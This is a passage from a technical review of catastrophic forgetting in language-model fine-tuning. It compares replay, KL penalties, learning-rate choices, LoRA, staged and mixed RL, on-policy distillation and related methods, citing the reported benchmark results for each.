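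The formula's average error is about 0.5% of the total loss. If the loss is 3 nats, that is 0.015 nats, nearly a quarter of the rise predicted for the largest model with 1% replay. Loss on web text is also a narrow measure of forgetting, because a model can predict web pages as well as before and still stop answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

The CapTrack experiments also show that mixing in other data doesn't always prevent damage. SFT did a lot of damage even though half of the examples came from outside the legal or medical domain.

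### Replay with the model's own text

Most people who fine-tune a model don't have its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues, in *Forgetting in Language Models*, get around this by having the model write its own replay text. They freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sample text from it, and train on

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the replay term. They tried two versions of that term. One is the ordinary training loss, which makes each token of the replay text more likely. The other is a KL penalty, which compares the tuned model's whole distribution over next tokens with the frozen copy's.

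The two versions push the model differently. For the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, the gradients are

$$\text{ordinary loss: } p_{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{1}[\text{token in the text}], \qquad \text{KL penalty: } p_{\text{tuned}} - p_{\text{start}}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30% at some position. When fine-tuning begins, the tuned model's probabilities match the frozen copy's, so the KL gradient is zero. The ordinary loss pushes towards whichever word appears in the training text. If the starting model generated that text, the pushes cancel on average, though a small batch leaves some noise. If the text comes from another author who always uses "dog", the pushes don't cancel, and the model learns to give "dog" a higher probability.

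Self-generated replay worked well in small tests. A model with 2 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, it completely forgot the earlier tasks as it learned new ones. When it generated examples before each new task and trained on those too, it forgot nothing. A larger model, with 205 million parameters, was fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. It forgot least with the KL penalty, whether the replay text was real pretraining data or the model's own. The ordinary loss was only slightly worse.

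An instruction-tuned model is harder to sample from. Its later training usually covers only the answers, so it may not be able to write realistic prompts. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that begins every text, it still produced text like that found in pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an article about Cinderella and some Python code.

They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its Verilog but lowered its average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated that drop, and it worked equally well whether the replay text came from the model itself or from the public pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. With the ordinary training loss, the source mattered a great deal, and replaying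 OLMo 3's data caused more forgetting than using no replay.

The reason is probably the same as in the "dog" example. With the ordinary loss, the model has to learn the OLMo text as well as the new task, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions on that text. This may also be why general data helped so little in the CapTrack experiments, if other authors or models wrote the general answers. Developers who can't get the original data would do better to use a KL penalty on substitute text than to train on it with the ordinary loss.

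The Verilog experiment tested only knowledge and science. Text sampled this way looks like web pages rather than conversations, so it may do less to protect instruction following or refusals.

### When the model has no room left

A model that has used all its capacity can't learn more without losing some of what it knows. Published estimates of a language model's capacity range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters can store roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens in total. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one got worse at English as it learned Spanish. For the heavily trained model,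 changing the strength of the penalty only changed how much Spanish it learned and how much English it lost.

A heavily trained model also starts out better at English, so it has more to lose. To control for this, the team pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, and the larger ones still forgot less. When the penalty was strong, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. In similar tests on mathematical text, though, adding replay made more difference than adding parameters.

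Bethune and colleagues' formula can't capture this effect, because all their models were pretrained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the formula may underestimate how much those models would forget.

But larger models don't always forget less. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of about 8,000 word problems from GSM8K. The average score on three general tests fell by 6.8 points for Gemma and by 14.5 points for Llama, which is twice the size. Llama also improved more in mathematics, by 16.6 points compared with 12.6 for Gemma.

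The starting model can also affect which skills suffer. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught two models facts about invented authors. The average loss on four other tests was similar, at 9.6 points for Qwen3 4B and 9.0 for Llama 3 8B. Llama would have looked safer if only general knowledge had been tested, because it lost 3.6 points on MMLU while Qwen lost 19.6. But on IFEval, which tests instruction following, Llama lost 21.7 points and Qwen lost 9.4.

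### Are the steps simply too large?

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that much of the damage in earlier studies came from learning rates, or step sizes, that were too high. (This is a different team from the one that averaged weights after RLHF.) In their main experiment, they trained three models on about 10,000 worked solutions to medical calculations, such as a patient's risk score. The table shows accuracy on those calculations, then the average over IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. Learning rates here and below are in millionths, so a rate of 5 means 0.000005.

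| Starting model | Rate 1: medical / general | Rate 5: medical / general |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.5% / 62.0% | 54.6% / 33.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.8% / 78.4% | 57.8% / 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9% / 67.3% | 55.1% / 26.6% |

On average, the higher learning rate raised scores on the medical task by 2.4 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 31 points. The data, the objective and the source of the answers were the same in both columns, so none of them can explain the difference.

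Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If $\Delta$ is the improvement on the new data and $\lambda$ is the size of each step, then under their assumptions

$$\text{rise in loss on old data} \;\le\; k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps reduce only the second term. The first stays the same however small the steps are, so the theory does not promise that a low enough rate will prevent all forgetting.

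A related result is that the largest safe step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of surprising tokens per example, meaning tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If a written-out solution has 100 surprising tokens and a bare label has one, the largest safe step for training on solutions is a tenth of that for labels. This fits an experiment on classifying products in an online shop. A step size of 5 did more damage than a step size of 1 when the training answers included reasoning, but the two did about equally well when the answers were only labels.

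Marek and colleagues also found, in very small models, that lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. They fine-tuned each model until it reached the same loss on Spanish. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. Models pretrained with a high learning rate also forgot less, even when all the models had the same loss before fine-tuning. Mixing replay into every batch let the researchers fine-tune at a high rate and finish much sooner without the usual forgetting.

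These results weaken some of the evidence against SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT only at learning rates at least twice the one that did so much damage in the medical experiment. Rates aren't strictly comparable between experiments, since batch size and training length also matter, but a search over lower rates might have found a better trade-off for SFT.

Chen and colleagues had less success with smaller steps. They trained models on the models' own correct answers at rates of 100 and 10, for either two or ten passes through the data. The lower rate caused less forgetting, but the models didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with more passes. The rate that worked for medical calculations was 1, a tenth of their lower rate, but their models would presumably have learned even more slowly at that rate.

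Perhaps small steps are enough when the model has little to learn. Lin and colleagues found that their models did badly on the medical task even though they already gave most tokens in the solutions a probability close to 1. A few unfamiliar facts, such as the conversion factor for a drug, seemed to cause the errors. Much more of the text is new when the training data consists of facts about invented authors. There, at the low learning rate, Qwen achieved only about 40% of the gain from ordinary SFT and Llama about 55%. But unfamiliar text can't explain the result of Chen and colleagues, whose models had generated the training answers themselves.

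### Slowing down when the loss is high

A developer doesn't have to use the same rate throughout. Prashant and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the rise in loss on old data at each step is at most about

$$C\,\eta\,\sqrt{L},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the current loss on the new data and $C$ is a constant. The reason is that the gradient can't be longer than a constant times $\sqrt{L}$, so a batch the model already predicts well can't move the weights far. Their method, FINCH, keeps this limit constant by setting the rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. Compared with a batch whose loss is 1, a loss of 4 halves the rate and a loss of 0.25 doubles it. In practice, the method uses a running average of the loss and never lets the rate exceed 50.

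Lin and colleagues proposed a different remedy, TALR, which keeps the rate unchanged and gives less weight to surprising tokens. It multiplies the loss on each token by $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token and $\tau$ controls the strength of the effect. On the medical calculations at a rate of 5, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the task score by only 1.7 points.

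The next table compares these methods on the facts about invented authors. Each cell gives accuracy on the facts, then the average change, in points, on the four other tests.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% / 0 | 52.8% / 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% / −9.6 | 83.3% / −9.0 |
| SFT with small steps | 65.8% / −1.5 | 69.5% / −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5% / −2.5 | 63.3% / −4.8 |
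| LoRA | 82.3% / −7.4 | 82.0% / −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% / +0.1 | 84.3% / −1.2 |

TALR learned only about a third as much as ordinary SFT. An invented name is surprising by definition, so giving surprising tokens less weight discards much of what the model is supposed to learn. FINCH learned as much as ordinary SFT and did almost no damage on these tests. Over two models and three kinds of new task, it cut the total change from a loss of 61.9 points to a loss of 3.9. (These totals let gains on some tests offset losses on others.)

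FINCH may not work for the reason its inventors give. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used a version of Adam, which removes much of the link between the loss and the length of a step. Since the loss falls during training, FINCH in effect starts slowly and speeds up. A fixed schedule that did the same might work as well.

Even with FINCH, Qwen's stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, rose by 9.1 points with FINCH and 14.7 with ordinary SFT.

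Other changes to the SFT loss have had mixed results, and their effects can depend on the starting model. Ki and colleagues tested entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens that contradict a confident prediction. It improved mathematics more than ordinary SFT did, but general scores also fell slightly more, with total drops of 7.9 points for Gemma and 16.2 for Llama. LfU, which keeps the model's internal representations stable, almost eliminated the drop in Llama's general scores but hardly helped Gemma.

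### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, to each weight matrix it adapts:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{start}} + \gamma AB.$$

The inner dimension of $A$ and $B$ is the rank, $r$, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The hope is that adjusting so few numbers will keep the model close to the starting model.

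*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B, after searching for the best learning rate for each method. Full fine-tuning on coding instructions reached 49.7% on HumanEval. After four passes through the data, LoRA reached 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Forgetting also grew with rank. On three tests of common sense and science, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64.

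Weaker learning does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less, because at rank 256 it matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. In mathematics, this advantage disappeared. After 16 passes, LoRA at rank 256 averaged 56.7% on the other tests, compared with 55.9% for full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off.

When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. The 2024 paper "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" had found that LoRA forgot less. However, Marek and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and LoRA is very sensitive to its learning rate, so a better rate might have changed the result. A small model trained from scratch may also behave differently from Llama 2, which the 2024 paper used.

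Step size matters for LoRA as well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both fitted the new task equally well, but could forget more at high learning rates. At low rates, LoRA can learn too little of the new task. At a rate of 1, the LoRA models of Lin and colleagues averaged only 18.1% on the medical calculations, compared with 53.4% for full fine-tuning.

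LoRA often reduces forgetting but doesn't reliably prevent it. In the experiment on invented authors, LoRA with settings tuned for the task learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning and prevented between a quarter and two fifths of the damage. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA also lost a substantial amount of older skill. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for that skill recovered about 4 percentage points.

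### A mild case

Fine-tuning can teach a model something entirely new with little downside. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) taught Qwen3 8B to write Form, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. The starting model solved none of 664 fully specified Form tasks. After LoRA training on a compressed copy of the model, with five passes through 4,633 examples, it solved 97.7%.

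MMLU fell from 76.5% to 73.9%, GSM8K from 92.0% to 90.5%, and HumanEval from 63.4% to 62.8%. Only the MMLU drop is clearly more than noise, because the GSM8K drop amounts to three problems out of 200 and the HumanEval drop to one out of 164. Chargeishvili credits LoRA with preventing catastrophic forgetting but compares the tuned model only with the starting model, so full fine-tuning on the same examples might have done equally little harm. The learning rate was 200, far above the rates that ruined general skills in the medical experiment. LoRA can use much higher rates than full fine-tuning because it changes the original weights only through $A$ and $B$.

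The data mixture made a much larger difference to Form itself. A version trained only on the 2,465 fully specified tasks solved 96.1% of such tasks, but only 29% of its programs ran when the instructions were more open-ended. With the full mixture, which also had open-ended programs, tutorial code and questions about the language, 83% ran. The narrow data had taught the model too little about Form and had not made it forget, although Chargeishvili describes the narrow training as destroying an ability. The starting model had scored zero on the same open-ended tasks, and with a short syntax guide in the prompt, it reached 34% while the narrowly trained model reached 62%.

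## How can one model be trained on several objectives without trading skills?

Developers of a general assistant want one model to solve contest mathematics, write software, follow instructions exactly and give answers that people like, and each of these has its own reward. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the usual difficulty a "see-saw", where improving one skill lowers another. Developers can train on the rewards one after another, mix them in one run, or train a separate specialist for each and then combine the specialists. Their technical reports describe all three approaches in detail but seldom test one against another.

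### One reward after another

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter model after each of its last three training stages. The first stage was reasoning RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The second was SFT, which taught the model to answer either with or without long reasoning. The third was general RL, which rewarded performance on over 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, tool use and matching human preferences. The table shows scores with long reasoning switched on.

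| Test | After reasoning RL | After SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Tool use (the developers' own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

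The trade-off is mild. The 2.4-point drop on AIME amounts to less than one of its 30 problems, and most of it came with the SFT stage, before general RL began. Programming scores fell by more than a point in each of the last two stages. The developers conjecture that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's handling of hard problems, and they accepted the loss. Their comparison includes no run that could test this conjecture, such as general RL with the hard problems mixed back in.

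NVIDIA's developers are more optimistic about training in stages. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), they ran RL one domain at a time and found that training on later domains rarely lowered scores on earlier ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat this claim for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, but they also saw noticeable swings in performance across skills as they added more kinds of training.

Yang and colleagues ordered the stages partly by which losses a later stage could repair. Training on instructions made the model's answers less appealing to people, while later preference training hardly affected instruction following, so instructions came first. This order worked only when preference training used long reasoning throughout. When it also included answers without long reasoning, instruction following fell so far that the earlier gains could not be fully recovered. They give no scores for these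 effects. They also attribute some losses in mathematics to RL that shortens the model's reasoning, and give no ablation for that either.

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports a controlled test in which RL on a second domain typically lowered performance on the first. The drop was much larger when the first domain was chat. The first stage also sometimes limited how much the model could learn in the second.

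### All rewards in one stage

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combines reasoning, tool-use tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage. According to the paper, this balances performance across the domains and avoids the forgetting common in staged training, but the paper includes no staged run for comparison.

Mixing objectives should help because each skill's reward can correct damage done by the others, but it can't remove conflicts between skills. In the example of interference, tasks A and B had the gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1), so a step on A alone made B worse. The average gradient is (0.5, 1), and a step of size 0.01 against it lowers A's loss by about 0.025 and leaves B's unchanged. Giving B more weight would improve B but slow A's progress.

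Developers therefore have to balance the objectives, which can be hard. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that it was difficult to get good performance in every domain from mixed RL, even with carefully tuned proportions. Cheng and colleagues tried a mixture of mathematics and code, which helped some skills and hurt others.

Yang and colleagues mix only domains that don't seem to conflict. One stage combined multiple-choice science questions (55%), tool use (30%) and structured output (15%), and no benchmark score fell over about 70 training steps. These tasks also have answers of similar length, so the hardware spends less time waiting for the longest ones. In a later stage on long documents, adding other domains hurt unrelated skills, so the team kept that stage separate.

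### Specialists as teachers

A specialist model can lose every skill outside its domain without much harm, because nobody will deploy it. The problem is combining several specialists' skills in one model.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* used specialist models in six domains to write training data for the final model. SFT on this data brought the final model to just below the specialists' level, and the mixed RL stage then closed the gap. SFT on other models' answers often does a lot of damage, but the final model started from the base model and had few post-training skills to lose.

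Many reports from 2026 use on-policy distillation instead. The model in training, called the student, learns from specialists as follows:

1. The developer picks a prompt and the specialist for its domain.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The specialist reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token. It writes nothing itself.
4. Each token $y_t$ gets a weight,
$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$
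where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far.
5. Training makes tokens with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 40%, the weight is +0.69 when the specialist gives it 80% and −2.3 when the specialist gives it 4%. On average, the weight at each position is minus the KL divergence from student to specialist, so it gets closer to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's. Unlike GRPO, distillation gives every token its own weight and needs only one answer to each prompt.

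The recipes differ. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists, scores only the tokens the student wrote, and switches off the original task rewards. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve specialists and compares the full distributions over next tokens. The report argues against SFT on the specialists' answers because the student would never see how to continue after its own mistakes. DeepSeek-V4 learns from more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

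On-policy distillation is efficient once the teachers exist. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, an 8-billion-parameter model started at 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. These figures exclude the compute used to train the larger model, and the experiment measured what the model learned rather than what it forgot.

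Distillation can also repair a model that has lost skills during staged RL. Yang and colleagues took three teachers from their own training run, and the mathematics teacher was the model before any RL. Distillation on mathematics alone raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps. This matched the teacher's level, so the earlier RL stages had presumably lowered the score by about two points. GRPO reached 91.0% in 25 steps.

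For human preferences, the teacher was a copy of the model that had already been trained on preferences. Distillation raised the score on hard Arena-Hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while direct preference training reached 80.7 in 160 steps. This comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the training of the teacher. *GLM-5* (2026) uses the same kind of repair in its last stage, with the final models from earlier stages as teachers.

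In the largest test, *MOPD* (2026), a student with 309 billion parameters matched or beat the relevant specialist on most benchmarks.

### When distillation does damage

The choice of teacher matters a great deal. *MOPD* also compares two mathematics teachers for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one derived from the same starting model as the student and one from outside. With a version of the objective that compares only the most likely next tokens, the student scored 51.8% on AIME 2025 with the related teacher and 0.9% with the outside one. The damage was mostly confined to mathematics. IFEval was 93.1% with the related teacher and 89.0% with the outside one, and a software engineering score was about a point higher with the outside one.

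The student generated its own text in both cases, so doing that wasn't enough to protect it, as in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments. A specialist trained from the same starting model as the student is probably a safer teacher because the two still make similar predictions for most tokens.

Standard on-policy distillation also substantially lowered a small Gemma 4 model's scores in mathematics, code and science in *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026). The remedy proposed there is to compare the specialist with its own starting model instead of with the student:

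$$\log \pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{specialist's start}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The student then learns only what specialist training changed in the teacher, and habits the teacher had before that training cancel out. These weights don't shrink as the student improves, which may be why KMed-31B was trained with a KL penalty in addition to this method.

Distilling one domain after another can bring the forgetting back. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned logic, mathematics and code in turn, and its score on one logic benchmark fell from 43.2 to 30.6 during the code stage. Adding distillation towards the previous version of the student raised the average score. (On another logic test, much of the apparent loss came from a parser that reads only one form of answer.)

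Some domains can dominate training even when all the specialists teach at once. *Open-MOPD* (2026) identifies answer length as one cause. Suppose a mathematics answer has 10,000 tokens and a chat answer has 500. If the loss is averaged over all tokens in a batch, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the mathematics answer counts 20 times as much. Yang and colleagues average within each answer first, so both count equally.

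### The same model as its own teacher

Most people who fine-tune a model have neither a specialist nor a reward, only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples to make the model its own teacher. The teacher is given a question and its example answer, and is asked for a response of its own. The student is the same model given only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The student learned less from a frozen teacher, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

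This teacher is closer to the starting model than an SFT model is. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with the example in its prompt, as expected, since the example contains the answer. With the example, its answers were 0.68 nats from the starting model's, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same examples.

The next table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average over six other tests. "Repair" means on-policy distillation from the starting model on general prompts.

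| Training | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more than those trained with SFT, and their average score on other skills fell by at most a point. Self-distillation on the science task still lowered IFEval from 74.3% to 66.8%, but SFT lowered it to 35.3%. When a single model was trained on all three tasks in turn, it retained the earlier ones with self-distillation but lost them with SFT.

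The comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each model in the table for its accuracy on the new task. Their lowest learning rate was 0.000005, five times the rate that did little harm in Lin and colleagues' medical experiments.

The method also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model learned less with it than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored 7 points higher with it. Training takes about four times as long as SFT, and the student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text" even though it was given no text. The method is also poor at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length.

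Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that, in their two-mode model, the old behaviour does not disappear if the examples have a strong enough effect. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO, so self-distillation looks like a better replacement for SFT than for RL.

### Learning new facts from documents

Padmanabhan and colleagues use a similar idea, called context distillation, to teach a model facts from documents. Their method, DiSC, gives two copies of the model a sentence from a document. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, also gets everything before that sentence. The student gets only the sentence and is trained to match the teacher's predictions of its tokens, so it has to store the information in the earlier sentences. The method takes little compute because neither copy generates text.

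They compared DiSC with ordinary fine-tuning on their invented news stories. To make the comparison fair, they also tried several learning rates for each method and kept the model that learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points on IFEval, MATH or HumanEval. These models are labeled "limited" in the table.

| Model and training | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
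| Qwen 2.5 7B: start | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning, limited | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 | 36.3 |
| DiSC, limited | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: start | 85.3 | 20.9 | 70.1 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.1 | 14.7 | 61.6 | 35.1 |
| Fine-tuning, limited | 82.0 | 20.5 | 70.1 | 33.9 |
| DiSC, limited | 79.1 | 19.9 | 65.2 | 44.9 |

A better learning rate alone removed most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. The two limited methods retain similar amounts partly because the selection rule requires it, so the news column is the more informative comparison, and DiSC leads there by 8 to 11 points. At the highest learning rate compared, Qwen lost 8.4 points on IFEval with DiSC and 14.9 with fine-tuning, and it still learned more with DiSC. The training text came from other writers, so a student can benefit from a nearby teacher without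 writing its own text.

The same experiments suggest that a laboratory should watch the skills that post-training improved most, such as mathematics and instruction following, because ordinary fine-tuning damaged these most. Across the seven general tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3 8B. Fine-tuning on new documents seems to push a model back towards its base version.

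### Preparing a model for later training

A developer who releases a model can't choose how other people will fine-tune it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* therefore changes the earlier training instead. Its method, FRPO, looks for a model whose reward would stay high even if later training moved it some distance, as measured by KL divergence. For each prompt, it replaces the average reward with

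$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

which is the average reward minus a penalty for inconsistency. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger, and a very large one gives ordinary GRPO. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is 2. Raising accuracy on a problem from 90% to 100% is then worth 0.126, and raising it from 0% to 10% is worth 0.080. With the average reward, both are worth 0.1. FRPO therefore pushes harder to make a nearly reliable skill fully reliable.

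The main test outside safety used RL to train Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on mathematics, then SFT with LoRA to train it on 25,000 coding examples. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and MBPP+ is a version of MBPP.

| Mathematics training | MATH-500: before / after coding | MBPP+: before / after coding |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 / 42.3 | 57.1 / 62.5 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 10$ | 73.0 / 44.5 | 57.9 / 62.2 |
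| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0 / 64.5 | 57.9 / 62.4 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73.4 / 53.6 | 57.9 / 61.8 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 73.4 / 59.3 | 57.1 / 61.7 |

With $\lambda = 2$, the model kept 22 more points in mathematics than the GRPO model and learned just as much coding. The GRPO model ended well below the 56.6% it had scored before any of this training, so the coding examples lowered its score by more than RL had raised it.

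The results don't change smoothly with $\lambda$. The dip at 0.5 suggests that some of the variation comes from the individual mathematics runs, since the team repeated only the coding stage for these averages. The theory also assumes that later training keeps the model within a certain distance of its starting point on the original prompts, which someone training only on code can't directly control. Even so, every FRPO model kept more of its mathematical skill than the GRPO model did after the same coding stage.
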